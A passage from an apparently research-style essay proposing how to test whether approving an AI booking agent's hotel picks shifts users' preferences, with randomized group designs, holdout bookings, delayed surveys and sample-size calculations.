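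Asking again some weeks later shows whether a change has lasted. The question shouldn't mention the agent's pick, because people may defend a choice once they know it is supposed to be theirs. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. They may well have been right, but agreeing with one's own words is easier than answering the question again. An agent could instead ask the user to make a new choice, such as between unfamiliar hotels in a new city.

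Waiting also helps because first reactions can mislead. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI that seeks a relationship with its users is most appealing in single conversations, and people can grow to like more functional models over time. But some users won't answer a later survey, and others will have stayed at the hotel by then, so their answers may reflect how well they slept.

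Finally, an agent could leave a random share of decisions to the user, perhaps one booking in ten. Because these bookings are random, the developer can compare them fairly with the rest. If the agent books quiet hotels 90% of the time but users choose them 50% of the time, the agent is misjudging what they want. The drawback is that users sometimes have to do the work they wanted to avoid. Developers would also have to combine many users' choices, because someone who takes ten trips a year would make only about one such choice a year.

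However, the agent may already have changed users' tastes by the time they choose for themselves. Their own bookings will then match the agent's, making it look accurate. Letting users make a random tenth of the bookings therefore shows whether the agent knows what they want now. To find out what they would have wanted without the agent, the developer has to leave some randomly chosen users without it for several months.

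### Testing approval itself

None of these remedies shows whether approving a choice changes what people want. To test that, researchers could recruit people planning a trip in about three months and first ask them to choose between pairs of hotels. An agent would use the answers to pick a hotel for each person, and a computer would pick another at random in the same price range. The researchers would randomly assign people to groups only after both hotels had been picked.

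| Group | What people do | People needed if $d = 0.4$ | People needed if $d = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Pick a hotel from a list, without the agent | 100 | 400 |
| Approve a tailored choice | Accept or refuse the agent's pick | 100 | 400 |
| Approve a random choice | Accept or refuse the random hotel | 100 | 400 |
| See the option | Look at one of the two hotels, with nothing to approve | 200 | 800 |

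The numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. The number in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The group that only sees a hotel has to be twice as large, because half of it sees the tailored pick and half sees the random one. Each approval group then has a comparison group that saw the same kind of pick but did not have to respond. Everyone would read the same neutral sentence above the hotel, so that nobody thinks a random pick is personal advice.

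The researchers would ask people to choose between new pairs of hotels right afterwards and again six weeks later, before anyone has travelled. They would measure how far each person's choices had moved towards the kind of hotel picked for them. In the second survey, they could also ask who found the hotel and why it is a good choice, to test whether people remember the choice as their own and have adopted reasons for it, as well as whether their taste has changed.

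If people asked to approve a random hotel shift their preferences further towards it than people who only see it, the request to approve must have made the difference, because chance decided both the hotel and the group. If both groups shift equally, familiarity is a better explanation. If approving matters only for tailored hotels, people may need to find a choice plausible before they adopt it.

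The people who choose for themselves are harder to compare, because their choices reveal their tastes and may also change them. Chen and Risen found the same problem in the older experiments. The researchers can avoid it by measuring how far the choosers' preferences shift towards the hotel the agent would have picked for them, whatever they chose. Comparing that shift with the shift among people who approved a tailored pick would show the effect of handing the decision to an agent.

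The analysis has to include people who refuse, which shrinks the average effect. If only 60% accept a random hotel and accepting it moves them by 0.4 standard deviations, the average difference is 0.24, and the researchers need about 270 people in each group. Some people will also drop out. In Chi and colleagues' study of AI-written goals, 29% didn't return after two weeks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 700 people to end up with 500. They can reduce the number they need by adjusting for each person's first answers. If those correlate with the later answers at 0.7, the experiment needs only about half as many people.

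Testing whether approval matters more for tailored picks than for random ones would require far more people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. To detect a gap of 0.2 between them, the researchers would need about 785 people in each of the four groups involved.

Even the larger version of the experiment could easily miss an effect of 0.1. That hardly matters for one hotel, but people may approve hundreds of an agent's choices in a year, and nobody knows whether the effects add up. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect this small, and would have to follow them through many approvals. That would be expensive for a university, but companies that run popular agents already have enough users.
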